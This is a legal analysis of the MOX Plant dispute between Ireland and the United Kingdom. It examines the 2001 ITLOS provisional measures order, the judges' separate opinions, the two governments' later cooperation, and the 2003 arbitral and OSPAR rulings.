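ITLOS looked only nine weeks ahead when it judged whether stopping the plant was urgent, but the duty to consult could last for years. It applied "pending a decision by the Annex VII arbitral tribunal". Mensah described the measure as binding only until the arbitral tribunal was constituted, but the operative words contain no such limit. In the land reclamation case, ITLOS took the broader view and said that its measures could continue to apply after the arbitrators were in place.

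### The reports due on 17 December

Each government had to send ITLOS an initial report by 17 December, and the president could ask for more information afterwards. This was standard, since article 95 of the ITLOS Rules requires parties to report the steps they have taken or propose to take to comply. The International Court of Justice may request such information but does not receive it automatically.

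A deadline for reports gives both governments a reason to start talking, because each has to describe its conduct in writing and knows that the other is doing the same. It is less clear what ITLOS can do if a report is unsatisfactory. Tomka and Hernández cite the legal scholar Shabtai Rosenne, who pointed out that ITLOS can make or change measures only if a party asks. If the judges read a poor report on 17 December, they could not order a delay on their own initiative.

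ITLOS also did not require the governments to send their reports to the arbitrators, who would soon take over the case. It added that requirement two years later in the land reclamation case.

### What ITLOS left out

The judges ordered the governments to start consultations "forthwith" but set no deadline for reaching agreement. A government that kept attending meetings and answering letters could probably claim indefinitely that it was complying.

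ITLOS did not list the documents either side had to produce, although the two governments had been arguing about specific reports since 1999. It also did not say how to handle confidential material. Britain had offered to discuss the frequency of shipments in confidence, and the judges could have made that offer binding. They could also have named an independent expert to examine the withheld figures or the security arrangements and tell Ireland whether they were adequate. Without one, Ireland still had to rely on what Britain chose to disclose.

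The two countries already had a channel for talks. Britain's Health and Safety Executive and Ireland's Radiological Protection Institute had signed an arrangement to exchange information in 1980, and their officials met every year. Britain told the judges that the 2001 meeting would be on 30 November, three days before the order. Ireland had alleged that the Foreign Office was blocking the renewal of a nuclear information agreement. Britain assumed Ireland meant this arrangement and called the allegation a misunderstanding. The judges did not give the agencies a role or set up a new body.

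The order's most important omission was a standstill, a pause in the disputed activity while the parties talk. Without one, BNFL could open the can of plutonium during the consultations. Lowe had told ITLOS that Ireland wanted "a delay of weeks, not years" and had suggested limiting any suspension to six months. At Britain's figure of £385,000 a week, six months would have cost about £10 million, and BNFL might also have lost customers. The judges did not explain why they rejected a short pause as well as an open-ended one.

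Finally, ITLOS set no consequence for failed talks. If Britain and Ireland consulted in good faith and still disagreed, the plant would open as planned. Ireland could make a new request, but the measure gave it a new argument for suspension only if it could show that Britain had refused to cooperate.

### Seventeen days

| Date | Event | Days since Ireland's request |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2001 | Ireland applies to ITLOS | 0 |
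| 19–20 November | Hearing | 10–11 |
| 3 December | Order | 24 |
| 17 December | First reports due | 38 |
| About 20 December | Planned introduction of plutonium | 41 |
| 6 February 2002 | Latest date for forming the arbitral tribunal | 89 |

Twenty-four days from request to order is fast for an international court, particularly with 21 judges and two days of argument. The order came in time, but if BNFL had kept to its original date of about 23 November, plutonium would already have been in the plant for about ten days when the judges read it out.

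The order came 17 days before the planned start-up. The governments had 14 of those days to begin consultations, exchange information and write their reports, which were due on the Monday before the Thursday start-up. If Ireland had learned something alarming from Britain's report and filed a new request that day, a second case moving at the same speed would have led to an order on 10 January, three weeks after the plutonium went in.

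Seventeen days was enough time to hand over existing documents and hold a meeting or two, but not to carry out a new environmental assessment or agree on an emergency plan. Ireland could therefore realistically expect the order to bring it information before the start-up, but hardly a chance to change the decision.

### If the test had covered the whole case

Under paragraph 1 of article 290, ITLOS can consider the whole period until its own final judgment. This longer period applied in the 1998 *Saiga* case, over a ship that Guinea had arrested, because the parties moved their dispute from planned arbitration to ITLOS. Mensah wrote that the length of the wait for a final decision made protection more appropriate.

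For Ireland, the biggest difference would have been over shipments. Britain expected to export MOX fuel after its assurances expired in October 2002. If the case had lasted three years, the assurances would not have covered most of that time, and ITLOS would have had to ask for longer ones or decide whether the shipments were dangerous. It would also have had to consider new work for THORP. Plender had told the judges that any increase in spent fuel imports depended on future contracts and that he could not yet say how large it would be.

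The risk of an accident or attack also grows with time. If the daily risk is small and constant, the total risk over three years is about 23 times the risk over the 48 days from the planned start-up to 6 February. Neither government had estimated the risk for any period, so it is impossible to say whether that increase would have been enough.

The longer period would have helped Ireland much less with routine discharges. Britain's Environment Agency had concluded that the plant would add less than 0.0001 per cent to Sellafield's annual liquid discharges of the same substances. Ten years at that rate would come to less than 0.001 per cent of what the site already discharged in one year. Philippe Sands, another of Ireland's lawyers, told the judges that Ireland did not challenge the low dose figures, but argued that any radioactive discharge into the sea was serious pollution, whatever its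 effect on human health. On that argument, Ireland did not need the longer period, because even the discharges before February were serious pollution. If the argument was wrong, several more years of discharges would probably still not have qualified.

The procedural claim did not depend on the longer period, because the chance to assess the plant before it started would end on 20 December either way.

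A longer suspension would also have been harder to justify. Keeping the plant idle for three years would have cost Britain about £60 million by its own weekly estimate, and BNFL would probably have lost its first customers. Courts have to weigh such losses against the applicant's rights, because the government they restrain may turn out to have been acting lawfully. Given the evidence in November 2001, ITLOS would probably have refused to stop the plant under the longer test too, although it might well have imposed conditions on shipments.

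The short period did not always rule out measures. In the land reclamation case of 2003, Singapore argued that measures were unnecessary because the arbitrators would be in place within a month, but ITLOS ordered them anyway. In the same year Ireland asked the MOX arbitrators, who could consider the period up to their own final award, for further measures. Lord Goldsmith complained to them that he was "rearguing an application that we had argued in November 2001".

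## How the judges explained and criticised the order

All 21 judges voted for the order, but their reasons conflict. Thirteen signed a joint declaration or wrote separately, and several complained that ITLOS had not properly explained why it let the plant start. The other eight, including the president, wrote nothing separately, so we cannot tell which argument persuaded the majority.

### Why the judges did not stop the plant

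In the *Joint Declaration of Judges Caminos, Yamamoto, Park, Akl, Marsit, Eiriksson and Jesus*, the largest group of judges admitted that people might have expected a suspension. They noted an "almost total lack of agreement on the scientific evidence" about the plant's possible effects on the Irish Sea. In the Southern Bluefin Tuna case, ITLOS had responded to scientific uncertainty by preserving the existing situation. Doing the same here would have meant keeping plutonium out of the plant.

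These seven judges supported the refusal anyway. Britain had given assurances about shipments and had said that starting the plant was not irreversible. More important to the judges, the two governments were barely cooperating, and the judges thought the most effective measure was to make the governments start at once. They hoped the talks would lead to a shared understanding of the science.

This explains why they wanted talks, but not why they wanted them without a pause. ITLOS could have ordered both, and a pause would have given the governments time to work on the scientific questions before plutonium entered the plant. The seven judges also accepted Britain's claim that the start-up could be reversed, although Ireland disputed this and BNFL had acknowledged that reversal would become much more costly.

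The tuna case, in which Australia and New Zealand objected to Japan's experimental fishing, is harder to distinguish from this one than ITLOS's refusal to suspend the MOX plant suggests. In his 2002 article, Mensah recalled that Japan had promised to end that year's programme by August but had promised nothing about later fishing, and the arbitral tribunal would not be ready by then. This was one of ITLOS's reasons for acting, even though the period was very short. Britain likewise made no promise about starting the plant, so its assurances explain why ITLOS did not restrict shipments but not why it let the plant open.

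*Separate Opinion of Judge Wolfrum* gave a better explanation. Like Britain, Wolfrum pointed out that the countries in the tuna case agreed on the state of the stock, while Ireland and Britain disagreed about both the present state of the Irish Sea and the effect of the plant. Ireland called the sea one of the most radioactively polluted in the world. The British judge, David Anderson, quoted a marine biologist's 2000 study in *Separate Opinion of Judge Anderson* that found no kind of man-made pollution was having a "widespread severe impact" there.

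The cases would still differ even if the judges had accepted Ireland's description of the sea. Every extra tuna caught makes a depleted stock smaller, whereas BNFL's predicted discharges were a tiny fraction of what Sellafield already released. The tuna measure was also milder, because it limited catches but let the three countries keep fishing, while Ireland wanted the plant to stay shut.

*Separate Opinion of Judge Mensah* relied mainly on timing. In Mensah's view, ITLOS could act only if there was a credible possibility of irreparable prejudice to a party's rights, or of serious harm to the sea, before the arbitral tribunal was in place. He added that judges who will not decide the case should avoid even appearing to decide it. ITLOS was therefore right not to dwell on long-term risks, about which "reasonable minds can and will probably differ".

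However, he added that ITLOS must also act against harm it can reasonably foresee, even if most of it would come after the short period. This didn't help Ireland, because the arbitrators could stop the plant in February and so prevent most of the later discharges. The qualification would help a state objecting to something nobody could stop or undo once it had begun.

Mensah also wished that ITLOS had stated its reason, which he took to be that nobody could reasonably expect any pollution of Ireland's waters before the spring. This is consistent with Britain's acceptance that the plant would discharge a little radioactivity because, as Wolfrum pointed out, UNCLOS defines pollution as introducing substances or energy likely to have harmful effects, for example on marine life. A discharge too small to do harm is not pollution under this definition, which is a serious problem for Ireland's argument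 that any radioactive discharge counted as serious pollution.

In *Separate Opinion of Judge Treves*, Treves took the refusal as a sign that both governments had brought the wrong evidence. They had argued about Sellafield's record and the plant's long-term safety, but had said little about whether starting the plant would, within a few months, significantly increase radioactivity in the Irish Sea or the risk of an increase. The precautionary principle guides decisions when the evidence is inconclusive, but Treves thought there was too little relevant evidence in this case even to discuss whether it was conclusive.

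His reading fits the record, since nobody had made a separate estimate for the start-up months. Future applicants can also learn from it what they would need to prove. But the operator is likely to hold most of the evidence about a plant's first weeks. Ireland had learned the starting date only from BNFL's lawyers, so it could not easily model what would follow.

Wolfrum went further and argued that the precautionary principle had no place in this decision. He doubted that it bound all states, though he noted that the OSPAR Convention contained it. He accepted Ireland's view that the principle requires a state wanting to carry out an activity to prove it harmless, but he gave two reasons why Ireland could not rely on it to get an interim order.

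One of his reasons was that ITLOS would have had to assess the radioactivity of the Irish Sea, the plant's likely effect and whether this violated Ireland's rights. Those questions were for the arbitrators, and interim measures should not anticipate the final judgment. His other reason was that interim orders would become automatic if an applicant only had to make a plausible allegation, although judges must consider the rights of both sides.

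The second reason is stronger, because an operator that had to prove within ten days that its plant would do no harm would almost always lose. However, this objection applies only to the version of the principle that Ireland argued for. The milder wording of the Rio Declaration would still require the applicant to show a serious threat.

The argument about anticipating the judgment would exclude too much. Under Article 290, judges must consider whether serious harm to the sea needs preventing, and they cannot do that without taking some view of the evidence. They had already taken a provisional view of jurisdiction without binding the arbitrators. Mensah's position is more workable, because he let ITLOS look at the evidence as long as it considered only the period before the arbitrators took over.

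Anderson added that, taken literally, the halt to shipments that Ireland requested would have required Britain to block foreign ships as well as its own, although UNCLOS gives ships of all states rights of passage. Countries that were not parties to the case could have lost those rights for a time. Because Britain gave assurances, ITLOS did not have to deal with this problem.

### Why they ordered cooperation

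The judges found no urgency in Ireland's requests but still ordered talks. Treves inferred that they had treated Ireland's rights separately. In his reading, they found no urgency in protecting the substantive right not to be polluted, but implicitly found it in protecting the procedural rights to cooperation and information. ITLOS never said this, but it is the simplest way to make the order consistent with article 290.

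Mensah's opinion is hard to reconcile with this. He agreed that provisional measures could protect at least some procedural rights, but he found no risk of irreparable prejudice to them before February. If the arbitrators later decided that Britain should have consulted Ireland or carried out a better assessment, they could order it to close the plant, or to "go back to the drawing board" and take the steps it had missed. By his own test, then, Ireland's procedural rights did not need interim protection, and ITLOS had no reason to order cooperation. He regretted that the judges had not discussed the point, but he didn't explain why he voted for the measure.

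In his article the following year, Mensah suggested that the measure was based on the need to prevent marine pollution instead of on Ireland's rights. That doesn't fit the order well, because ITLOS relied on rights arising from the duty to cooperate and made no finding of serious harm to the sea.

Mensah also overlooked Ireland's best point about timing. Ireland had said that it would lose its right to a prior assessment if the plant opened before a ruling on the merits. He answered that ITLOS could look ahead only to the formation of the arbitral tribunal, but the start-up was due on 20 December, well within that period. His conclusion therefore depends entirely on his claim that the loss was reparable. That claim is only partly convincing, because a late assessment could not include the option of never contaminating the plant.

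Wolfrum gave cooperation the most weight. He called it the *Grundnorm*, or basic norm, of the UNCLOS rules on protecting the sea, and said it balances national sovereignty against the interests of the wider community.

He also saw a legal difficulty that ITLOS had not addressed. UNCLOS mostly imposes obligations, and under a treaty with many parties, one state's obligation does not automatically give each of the others a right. He answered that Ireland had at least a legally protected interest in Britain's cooperation over the Irish Sea. That reasoning works for a neighbour on a shared sea, but a distant state could not assume that it had the same interest.

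Anderson wanted ITLOS to refuse Ireland's requests and, instead of ordering any measures, encourage more contact between the governments, including on security precautions. His model was the Great Belt case, in which the International Court of Justice refused interim measures and said that negotiation between the parties was "to be welcomed".

He argued that the necessary cooperation already existed. Article 123 allows states around a semi-enclosed sea to coordinate through a regional organisation instead of directly. European bodies managed fishing in the Irish Sea. Euratom (the European nuclear energy community), the European Community and OSPAR dealt with environmental protection, including radiation monitoring, and an international council coordinated marine research. He thought these arrangements fully covered the monitoring and pollution measures that ITLOS ordered. The broad duty to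 exchange information went beyond articles 123 and 197, and he thought it better suited to ordinary diplomacy.

The criticism is fair, because the measure gave no role to the existing bodies. But those bodies had not given Ireland the information it wanted about the plant, and the letters it sent through ordinary diplomacy had gone unanswered for months. A remark from the judges, unlike an order, would not have obliged either government to report by 17 December. Great Belt is also an awkward precedent, because Denmark had given an undertaking in that case and Britain had given no comparable one about the plant's start-up.

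### Was the order coherent?

Székely, in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Székely*, wanted to suspend the plant but still voted for the order. He said that if he had dissented, the other judges would have ordered the same measures on the basis of an explicit finding that Ireland had not shown a risk of irreparable prejudice or serious harm before February. Anderson wanted that finding, but Székely considered it unacceptable.

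So the tribunal probably kept its refusal to one sentence to get a unanimous vote. The judge Ireland had appointed and the British judge could both accept that sentence because it left out the point on which they disagreed. Unanimity may have given the order more authority, but the short refusal left Ireland without a clear explanation of what it had failed to prove.

Székely then asked why, if the start-up was not urgent, the governments had to begin talks at once and report "three short days" before it. He concluded that Britain had to hear Ireland's views in time to reconsider the starting date. He thought Britain would run "perilous risks and potential liabilities" if it ignored its duty to cooperate.

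ITLOS could consistently refuse to stop the plant and still order urgent talks. Talks burden the parties very little, so judges need less evidence to order them than to order a shutdown. But Székely was right that the timing makes most sense if the information was meant to be of some use before 20 December. He went too far in treating this as a duty to reconsider, since ITLOS could easily have written such a duty into the order.

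He also found it "truly striking" that ITLOS told the governments to devise measures against pollution after choosing to believe that there would be none. This objection is weaker, because the suspension ITLOS refused would have covered only the next few weeks, while the pollution measures concerned the whole operation of the plant. ITLOS had also reported Britain's claim that the risk was infinitesimally small without endorsing it.

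His most serious charge was that the judges gave Britain the benefit of the doubt "without any basis in law or in science". He said Britain had offered no evidence for its claim about pollution. He was wrong about discharges, because Britain had produced dose estimates, including the Environment Agency's, and Ireland's counsel did not challenge them.

He had a better case on security and reversibility. Britain kept its security measures secret, and it told the judges that decommissioning was possible but would cause "technical and financial difficulties". His complaint about independence was also partly right. He called the 1993 environmental statement "surprisingly empty and superficial" and pointed out that it contained only BNFL's own assertions. Anderson replied in effect that independent experts had reviewed the project for the European Commission, although they had relied on information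 from Britain.

Székely thought the inadequate statement was enough on its own to justify suspension, because environmental assessment is a central tool for preventing harm. He also concluded that Britain had violated article 206. That was a final judgment on one of Ireland's main claims after a two-day hearing, which is what Wolfrum had warned against. ITLOS could have taken the more modest course of finding that there was a serious question about the assessment, that starting up the plant would make a later answer less useful, and that a pause of a few weeks was therefore reasonable. None of the published opinions discusses this option.

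He also objected that ITLOS had looked at the plant in isolation, ignoring Sellafield's accidents and poor safety record. Caminos and colleagues had the stronger legal position, since Ireland was not asking anyone to stop the site's other activities. But the operator's safety record is surely relevant to the chance of an accident at its next plant, and ITLOS could have considered it without ruling on the rest of the site.

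Székely said that ITLOS sometimes resembled "more a diplomatic exercise than a judicial one". Ivan Shearer, an ad hoc judge in the tuna case, had made the same complaint about that order, although he too had voted for it. Székely cited a rule in ITLOS's Statute that a judgment must state its reasons. The rule refers to judgments and this was an interim order, but Mensah, Treves and Wolfrum, who all agreed with the refusal, also wanted a fuller explanation.

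Treves was more positive about the talks between the governments. He expected them to keep the dispute from getting worse and to clarify what the governments disagreed about before the arbitrators met. That clarification would have been valuable because so much of the evidence had been irrelevant.

### Starting the plant at Britain's own risk

Mensah thought Britain was running a "greater risk" by starting the plant, because the arbitrators might later order it to change or stop what it was doing. Wolfrum agreed. He said this risk to Britain was the only reason Ireland had given for suspending the plant before the arbitrators took over, and that Britain should decide whether to take it.

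This principle is sensible in many disputes. If an operator that goes ahead during a lawsuit must bear the full consequences of losing, it has a good reason to wait when its case is weak, and it usually knows more about its project than the judges do. The judges also avoid imposing losses on a party that may turn out to be acting lawfully.

But the argument weighs a financial risk to Britain against an environmental risk to Ireland. If an accident had contaminated the Irish coast in January, BNFL's loss of its investment would not have helped Ireland. The operator's financial risk can protect a neighbour only if serious physical harm is unlikely before the final ruling. The evidence on routine discharges supported that assumption, but the evidence on accidents and attacks was much thinner.

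The argument also assumes that start-up would not affect the later decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant will earn £300 million after running costs and that cleaning it up will cost £100 million once plutonium has been inside. Before start-up, going ahead is worth £200 million. After start-up, the owner must pay for the clean-up whenever the plant closes, so carrying on is worth about £300 million more than closing. If the project causes £250 million of harm to a neighbour, a government that counts all these costs will cancel it before start-up but continue it afterwards.

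The government in this example is right to ignore sunk costs, which it can no longer avoid. By starting the plant, the operator has made continuing look better than stopping, even though the neighbour's loss hasn't changed.

Whether this would hurt Ireland depended on which of Mensah's two remedies the arbitrators ordered. If they ordered Britain to close the plant because it was unlawful, Britain would bear the clean-up cost, which would not affect the result. If they ordered Britain to do a proper assessment, British ministers would decide again, this time about a plant that already contained plutonium. Ireland's strongest claims were procedural, so it was more likely to get the second remedy, which gave it much less protection.

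ITLOS could have dealt with this by stating that Britain could not later rely on costs it incurred after the order. It could also have accepted a promise from Britain to that effect, as it accepted the assurances on shipments. Either step would have meant that the start-up really was at Britain's own risk, at least before the arbitrators. But ministers reconsidering the plant would still have had a financial reason to keep it open, because the British government owned BNFL.

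Britain's risk also depended on the arbitrators reaching a decision at all. The arbitrators in the tuna case had declined jurisdiction, and some of the judges were uneasy about jurisdiction here too because of article 282, the rule on other binding procedures that Britain had invoked.

*Separate Opinion of Vice-President Nelson* (2001) describes the article as a hurdle that a state must clear before it can use UNCLOS's compulsory procedures. Nelson worried that ITLOS's reasoning about parallel treaties could leave the article with no effect. *Separate Opinion of Judge Jesus* (2001) also criticises the reasoning as too narrow. Jesus allowed Ireland's case to proceed because its OSPAR claim was narrower and concerned a different dispute. If the two disputes had been the same, he would have sent Ireland to the OSPAR arbitrators. Anderson doubted both the reasoning and the conclusion.

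Wolfrum, by contrast, said that states must agree explicitly if they want another court to decide their UNCLOS disputes. Treves added that Britain's reading would have split a single dispute among several courts and taken it away from the only tribunal that could hear all of it.

Ireland therefore had to win on jurisdiction, then on the merits, and then persuade the arbitrators to order closure. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of success once Ireland had reached it, the chance of closure would have been about one in three. That would still be a real risk for an operator, but a much smaller one than judges suggest when they say it is proceeding at its own risk.

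### What legal scholars made of the order

Legal scholars also gave much of their attention to jurisdiction. *The Mox Plant Case* (2003), an article in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*, concentrates on Britain's challenges to jurisdiction and ITLOS's answers. *The MOX Plant Litigation* (2008) is about the wider litigation, including the overlap between international tribunals and the division of powers between the European Community and its members. These questions matter to lawyers but have little bearing on whether a consultation order was a good substitute for suspension.

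Tanaka (2004) addressed that question more directly in *Lessons from the Protracted Mox Plant Dispute*. Tanaka accepts that ITLOS tried to encourage dialogue but argues that the tribunal could not address the root cause, which was that UNCLOS had no adequate procedure for assessing cross-border environmental effects when the dispute began. BNFL had decided to build the plant in 1992, nine years before ITLOS heard the case.

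Tanaka proposed adding a protocol to UNCLOS that would apply assessment procedures from the start of a controversial project and include an effective way to settle disputes. Tanaka's article compares existing international systems on practical matters such as which projects need an assessment, what the documents must contain, when to notify other states and what a state can do if nobody notifies it.

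This explains well why the order came too late to influence the most important decisions. An assessment is most useful while the government can still choose a different design or decide not to build. But a protocol binds only the states that accept it, and a government that expects to host risky projects has an obvious reason to stay out. The lack of a general procedure also doesn't explain why the order contained no list of documents and no deadline for the talks.

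Mensah, one of the judges, published the main defence of the order. His article described interim measures as an exceptional remedy and said that protecting one party should not cause serious and avoidable damage to the other. He concluded that ITLOS was fully aware of the special limits on its power before an arbitral tribunal exists and had made serious efforts to respect them. This is a reasonable defence of the refusal to suspend the plant, but it isn't independent, and it doesn't resolve his own earlier doubts about whether Ireland's procedural rights needed protection.

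Tomka and Hernández also favoured caution. They quoted Wolfrum's warning about anticipating the final judgment and said that an interim measure should not amount to a judgment in favour of part of the claim. They thought such measures could still matter after they expired. The arbitrators in the tuna case declined jurisdiction and revoked ITLOS's measures, but said that the parties could not disregard the effects of the order or the decisions made to comply with it.

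## Whether the two governments cooperated, December 2001 to July 2003

### The plant starts on schedule

Campaigners treated the order as a victory. Greenpeace, in *United Nations tribunal judgement should stop UK plutonium MOX plant* (2001), called it "a red not a green light" for MOX production. ITLOS had told both governments not to aggravate the dispute, and Greenpeace argued that starting the plant would obviously do so. This argument is hard to accept, because the judges had just refused to stop the plant and had left the remark about aggravation out of the part of the order they voted on. Greenpeace also said that BNFL could not move anything into or out of Sellafield during the arbitration, and that the return of the rejected fuel from Japan was now in doubt. But Britain had worded its assurances to exclude both ordinary THORP shipments and that fuel.

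According to The Irish Times' *New legal cases will fail to prevent damage*, the Irish government was already considering further legal action to stop the plant, under the OSPAR and Euratom treaties, though any new case would come too late to keep plutonium out. At least one meeting between the two governments in those 17 days was for Ireland's existing OSPAR case, about the consultants' reports. The arbitrators met both governments in London on 8 December, five days after the ITLOS order, and let Ireland extend its claim to the second report.

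The consultations did not delay the plant's start-up. Britain's Health and Safety Executive consented to it two days after the governments' first reports were due. BNFL introduced plutonium at 2.15 the next morning, 20 December, as a company spokesperson confirmed in The Irish Times' *Irish group protests outside MOX plant*. More than 70 Irish demonstrators were protesting at the site. Joe Jacob, the Irish minister responsible for nuclear safety, called the start-up "an act of supreme arrogance".

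The Independent reported that BNFL first put in a plutonium fuel rod to calibrate the plant. A fuel rod is sealed, so the contamination Ireland feared probably began a little later, when BNFL fed in powder. If Ahlstrom was right in *MOX plant start-up widely condemned* that the plant would make usable pellets within two or three weeks, the powder must have gone in by then, before the arbitral tribunal existed. The English Court of Appeal rejected the campaigners' challenge, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Bid to halt SMP rejected*, and BNFL promised a "phased and prudent ramp-up".

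The two reports of 17 December do not appear to be public. The ITLOS page for the case has the hearing transcripts, the order and the judges' opinions, but apparently not the reports. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Britain gave Ireland anything new before the start-up, or whether Ireland asked for anything specific. Britain did not change the starting date, though it may have reconsidered it, as Székely had expected.

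### Many channels, few answers

The two governments had many ways to communicate. In its written reply to Britain's defence, Ireland (2003) discussed ten, including embassy contacts, a UK–Ireland contact group, the British-Irish Council, exchanges between the radiation protection agencies, and two draft agreements, one on coastguards and one on early notification. Ireland complained that Britain had listed them without answering the charge that they had not produced satisfactory cooperation. It also complained that Britain's defence did not address the letters of 1998 to 2001.

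The governments also kept arguing about documents. Britain's evidence about THORP's future workload relied on reprocessing contracts that the arbitrators had not seen. On 4 February 2003 Ireland asked to see them, and Britain refused. The contracts mattered because Ireland's case now rested mainly on the extra work that the MOX plant would bring to THORP.

Ireland also complained about ships. On 15 and 16 September 2002, the *Pacific Pintail* and *Pacific Teal*, probably bringing the rejected fuel back from Japan, passed through the zones where Ireland is responsible for pollution response and for search and rescue. In its reply, Ireland included a map of the voyage and disputed how many shipments to expect and what Britain's assurances about them meant.

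The United Kingdom (2003) answered in April that the existing channels were adequate, but offered to review how well they worked. It also said it would allow more reprocessing at THORP only after a consultation that Ireland could join. Part of its chapter on cooperation is confidential, so the public record of these contacts is incomplete.

Shortly before the hearing in June 2003, the British energy minister said he had recently talked to the Irish environment minister. According to Times Higher Education's *Energy minister defends UK over Irish allegations on MOX fuel manufacture*, he hoped for a "more cooperative and constructive approach" once the case was over. ITLOS had ordered the two governments to cooperate during the case, though the remark is understandable from a minister whose government was being sued.

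### The hearing stops after four days

The arbitral tribunal began hearing the main case in The Hague on 10 June 2003. Its president was Thomas Mensah, who had voted for the 2001 order as an ITLOS judge. On 13 June he announced that the arbitrators were suspending the case.

The reason was Britain's earlier objection based on European law. The European Community was a party to UNCLOS alongside its member states, which had transferred some of their powers to it. If the articles Ireland relied on fell within the Community's powers, Ireland might have no standing to sue under them, and the European Court of Justice might be the only court that could hear the dispute. On 15 May the European Commission had told the European Parliament that it was considering legal action on this point, but the arbitrators learned of this only five days before the hearing.

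Neither government argued that the European Court had exclusive jurisdiction over the whole of UNCLOS, but both accepted that if it did, the arbitrators would have none. The arbitrators thought it wrong to go ahead and risk two conflicting and binding decisions. They suspended the case until 1 December at the latest, while admitting that the delay might be much longer. (The European Court did not rule until 2006.)

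The delay was bad for Ireland because the plant was running and the judgment that was supposed to make Britain bear the risk of starting it now had no date. Ireland told the arbitrators that it had made its claims more urgent. The arbitrators offered to consider new interim measures, and Ireland filed its request on 16 June.

### Ireland asks for particular documents and figures

Ireland's *Request for Further Provisional Measures* (2003) was far more precise than the 2001 order. The table pairs the request's main items with the closest parts of the ITLOS measure.

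| ITLOS measure, 2001 | Ireland's request, 2003 |
|---|---|
| Exchange further information about consequences for the Irish Sea | Monthly discharge figures for each radioactive substance, separately for the MOX plant and THORP; all research by or for the British government or BNFL on how those discharges affect the sea; Sellafield's safety reports, including calculations of accident risk, with a right to copy them |
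| Monitor risks or effects | The monthly volume of liquid waste in the storage tanks and the volume turned into glass; full details of every reportable accident; the results of security reviews since 11 September 2001 |
| Devise measures against pollution, "as appropriate" | No liquid discharges from the MOX plant; other discharges from the two plants no higher than in 2002; consultation before any extra work at either plant; the expected date and time of each ship's arrival, then daily reports on its progress; coastguard liaison; joint emergency planning |

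It would have been easy to tell whether Britain had complied with most of these items, for example by checking whether the June figures had arrived. The list also covered THORP and the waste tanks, which ITLOS had not mentioned. Ireland offered to keep what it received under the cooperation items confidential, which partly addressed Britain's usual reason for refusing.

Ireland no longer asked for the plant to close, but Britain replied that some of the measures Ireland wanted would in effect close it for at least some months. The most obvious example was a ban on liquid discharges, since cleaning the plant produces waste water.

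Finally, Ireland asked that Britain take no step that would prevent it from giving full effect to an environmental assessment if the arbitrators later ordered one. This might have kept a late assessment from being pointless. On the last day of argument, Ireland replaced the request with a proposal that both governments promise not to prejudice each other's rights under the eventual decision. The new version was more balanced but vaguer.

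### Order No. 3

The arbitrators answered on 24 June, eight days after the request. In the text published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, they were unanimous.

Unlike ITLOS, the arbitrators could consider the whole period until their final decision. Britain said nothing had changed since 2001, but the arbitrators held that the longer wait was a change that could justify new measures.

Ireland still lost on discharges because the arbitrators found it had not shown that operating the MOX plant would seriously harm the sea before the final decision. They quoted Ireland's Attorney General, Rory Brady, who had conceded when opening the case that the level of the plant's discharges was "not of a significant magnitude". The arbitrators had much more written evidence than ITLOS but reached the same conclusion, so the short period in 2001 was probably not why Ireland failed to get an order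 against the discharges.

The arbitrators would order measures to protect Ireland's rights only if the need was urgent and the harm would be irreparable, the test Britain had argued for in 2001. They found that discharges met neither condition, partly because of a letter Britain had sent on 13 June. Britain wrote that there were no current proposals for new reprocessing contracts at THORP, and that it would not authorise further reprocessing without a consultation open to Ireland. As in 2001, a British assurance removed part of the case for an order. The assurance also gave Ireland some of what it had asked for.

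The arbitrators refused the measure on environmental assessment because the question belonged to the main case and because neither version of Ireland's request made clear what Britain had to do. The second reason is a fair criticism of Ireland's revised text, but it fits a little awkwardly with their decision, in the same order, to affirm the ITLOS measure, which was hardly clearer.

Ireland acknowledged some improvement in cooperation since December 2001 but listed continuing difficulties, and Britain responded to each. The arbitrators said they did not need to settle this factual dispute. They were satisfied that there had been "an increased measure of co-operation and consultation", but were concerned that it "may not always have been as timely or effective as it could have been".

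The arbitrators' finding is the best independent evidence of how the order worked, but it is modest evidence. They did not say which documents had come late or who was at fault, and they did not find that either government had broken the order. Their finding also cannot show that the order caused the improvement, because Ireland was bringing two lawsuits at the time and both governments had reason to look cooperative to the people who would judge them.

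The arbitrators attributed the trouble to the many agencies involved and the lack of secure arrangements between the governments, at a suitable level, to coordinate them. This fits Ireland's complaint that there were many channels and few answers. The arbitrators recommended that the governments set up such arrangements and carry out the review that Britain had offered, but they did not order either step. They also decided that no further order on cooperation was needed "at this stage". Ireland therefore gained no right to the monthly figures, safety reports or shipping notices.

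The arbitrators also pointed out that Ireland could have asked them to change the 2001 measure at any time since February 2002. Ireland had waited 16 months, perhaps because it expected a quick final judgment, and the delay made it harder to argue that the measure was failing badly.

Order No. 3 improved on the 2001 order in some ways. It moved the call not to aggravate the dispute into the operative part. It also required the governments to report on compliance to each other and to the arbitrators by 12 September and again by 17 November. The arbitrators would keep the need for further measures under review. In the Oireachtas debate *Nuclear Plants* (2003), Ireland's environment minister, Martin Cullen, told parliament that both governments had submitted separate reports by the first deadline and that officials were still talking. The two governments reached an agreement in 2004.

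### The OSPAR award of 2 July 2003

Eight days after Order No. 3, the OSPAR arbitrators decided whether Ireland could see the full reports by PA Consulting and Arthur D. Little. Their award appears in the United Nations' *Proceedings pursuant to the OSPAR Convention* (2003).

Article 9 of the OSPAR Convention says that public authorities must give information to anyone who makes a reasonable request, within two months at most. It covers available information on:

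- the state of the maritime area;
- activities or measures "adversely affecting or likely to affect it";
- activities or measures introduced in accordance with the convention.

A state may refuse to disclose information on certain grounds, including commercial confidentiality. Ireland sorted the missing information into 14 categories. Some were plainly commercial, such as the price of MOX fuel and the chance of winning more contracts. Others were about the plant's size and operation, such as its maximum throughput, its lifespan and the likely number of plutonium and fuel shipments.

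Britain had withheld this material to protect BNFL. PA Consulting had removed anything that could breach BNFL's contracts, help competitors take its customers or compare costs, or let customers work out its economics. It also removed details of plutonium quantities, locations and movements for security reasons. PA consulted BNFL about what to remove, and the Environment Agency made the final decision. For the second report, Arthur D. Little proposed a public version, BNFL objected, and ministers decided. The transcript in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Dispute Concerning Access to Information Under Article 9 of the OSPAR Convention* (2002) records that Brady read out a British letter at the hearing, refusing to release the PA report on the grounds that disclosure would cause BNFL "unacceptable commercial harm".

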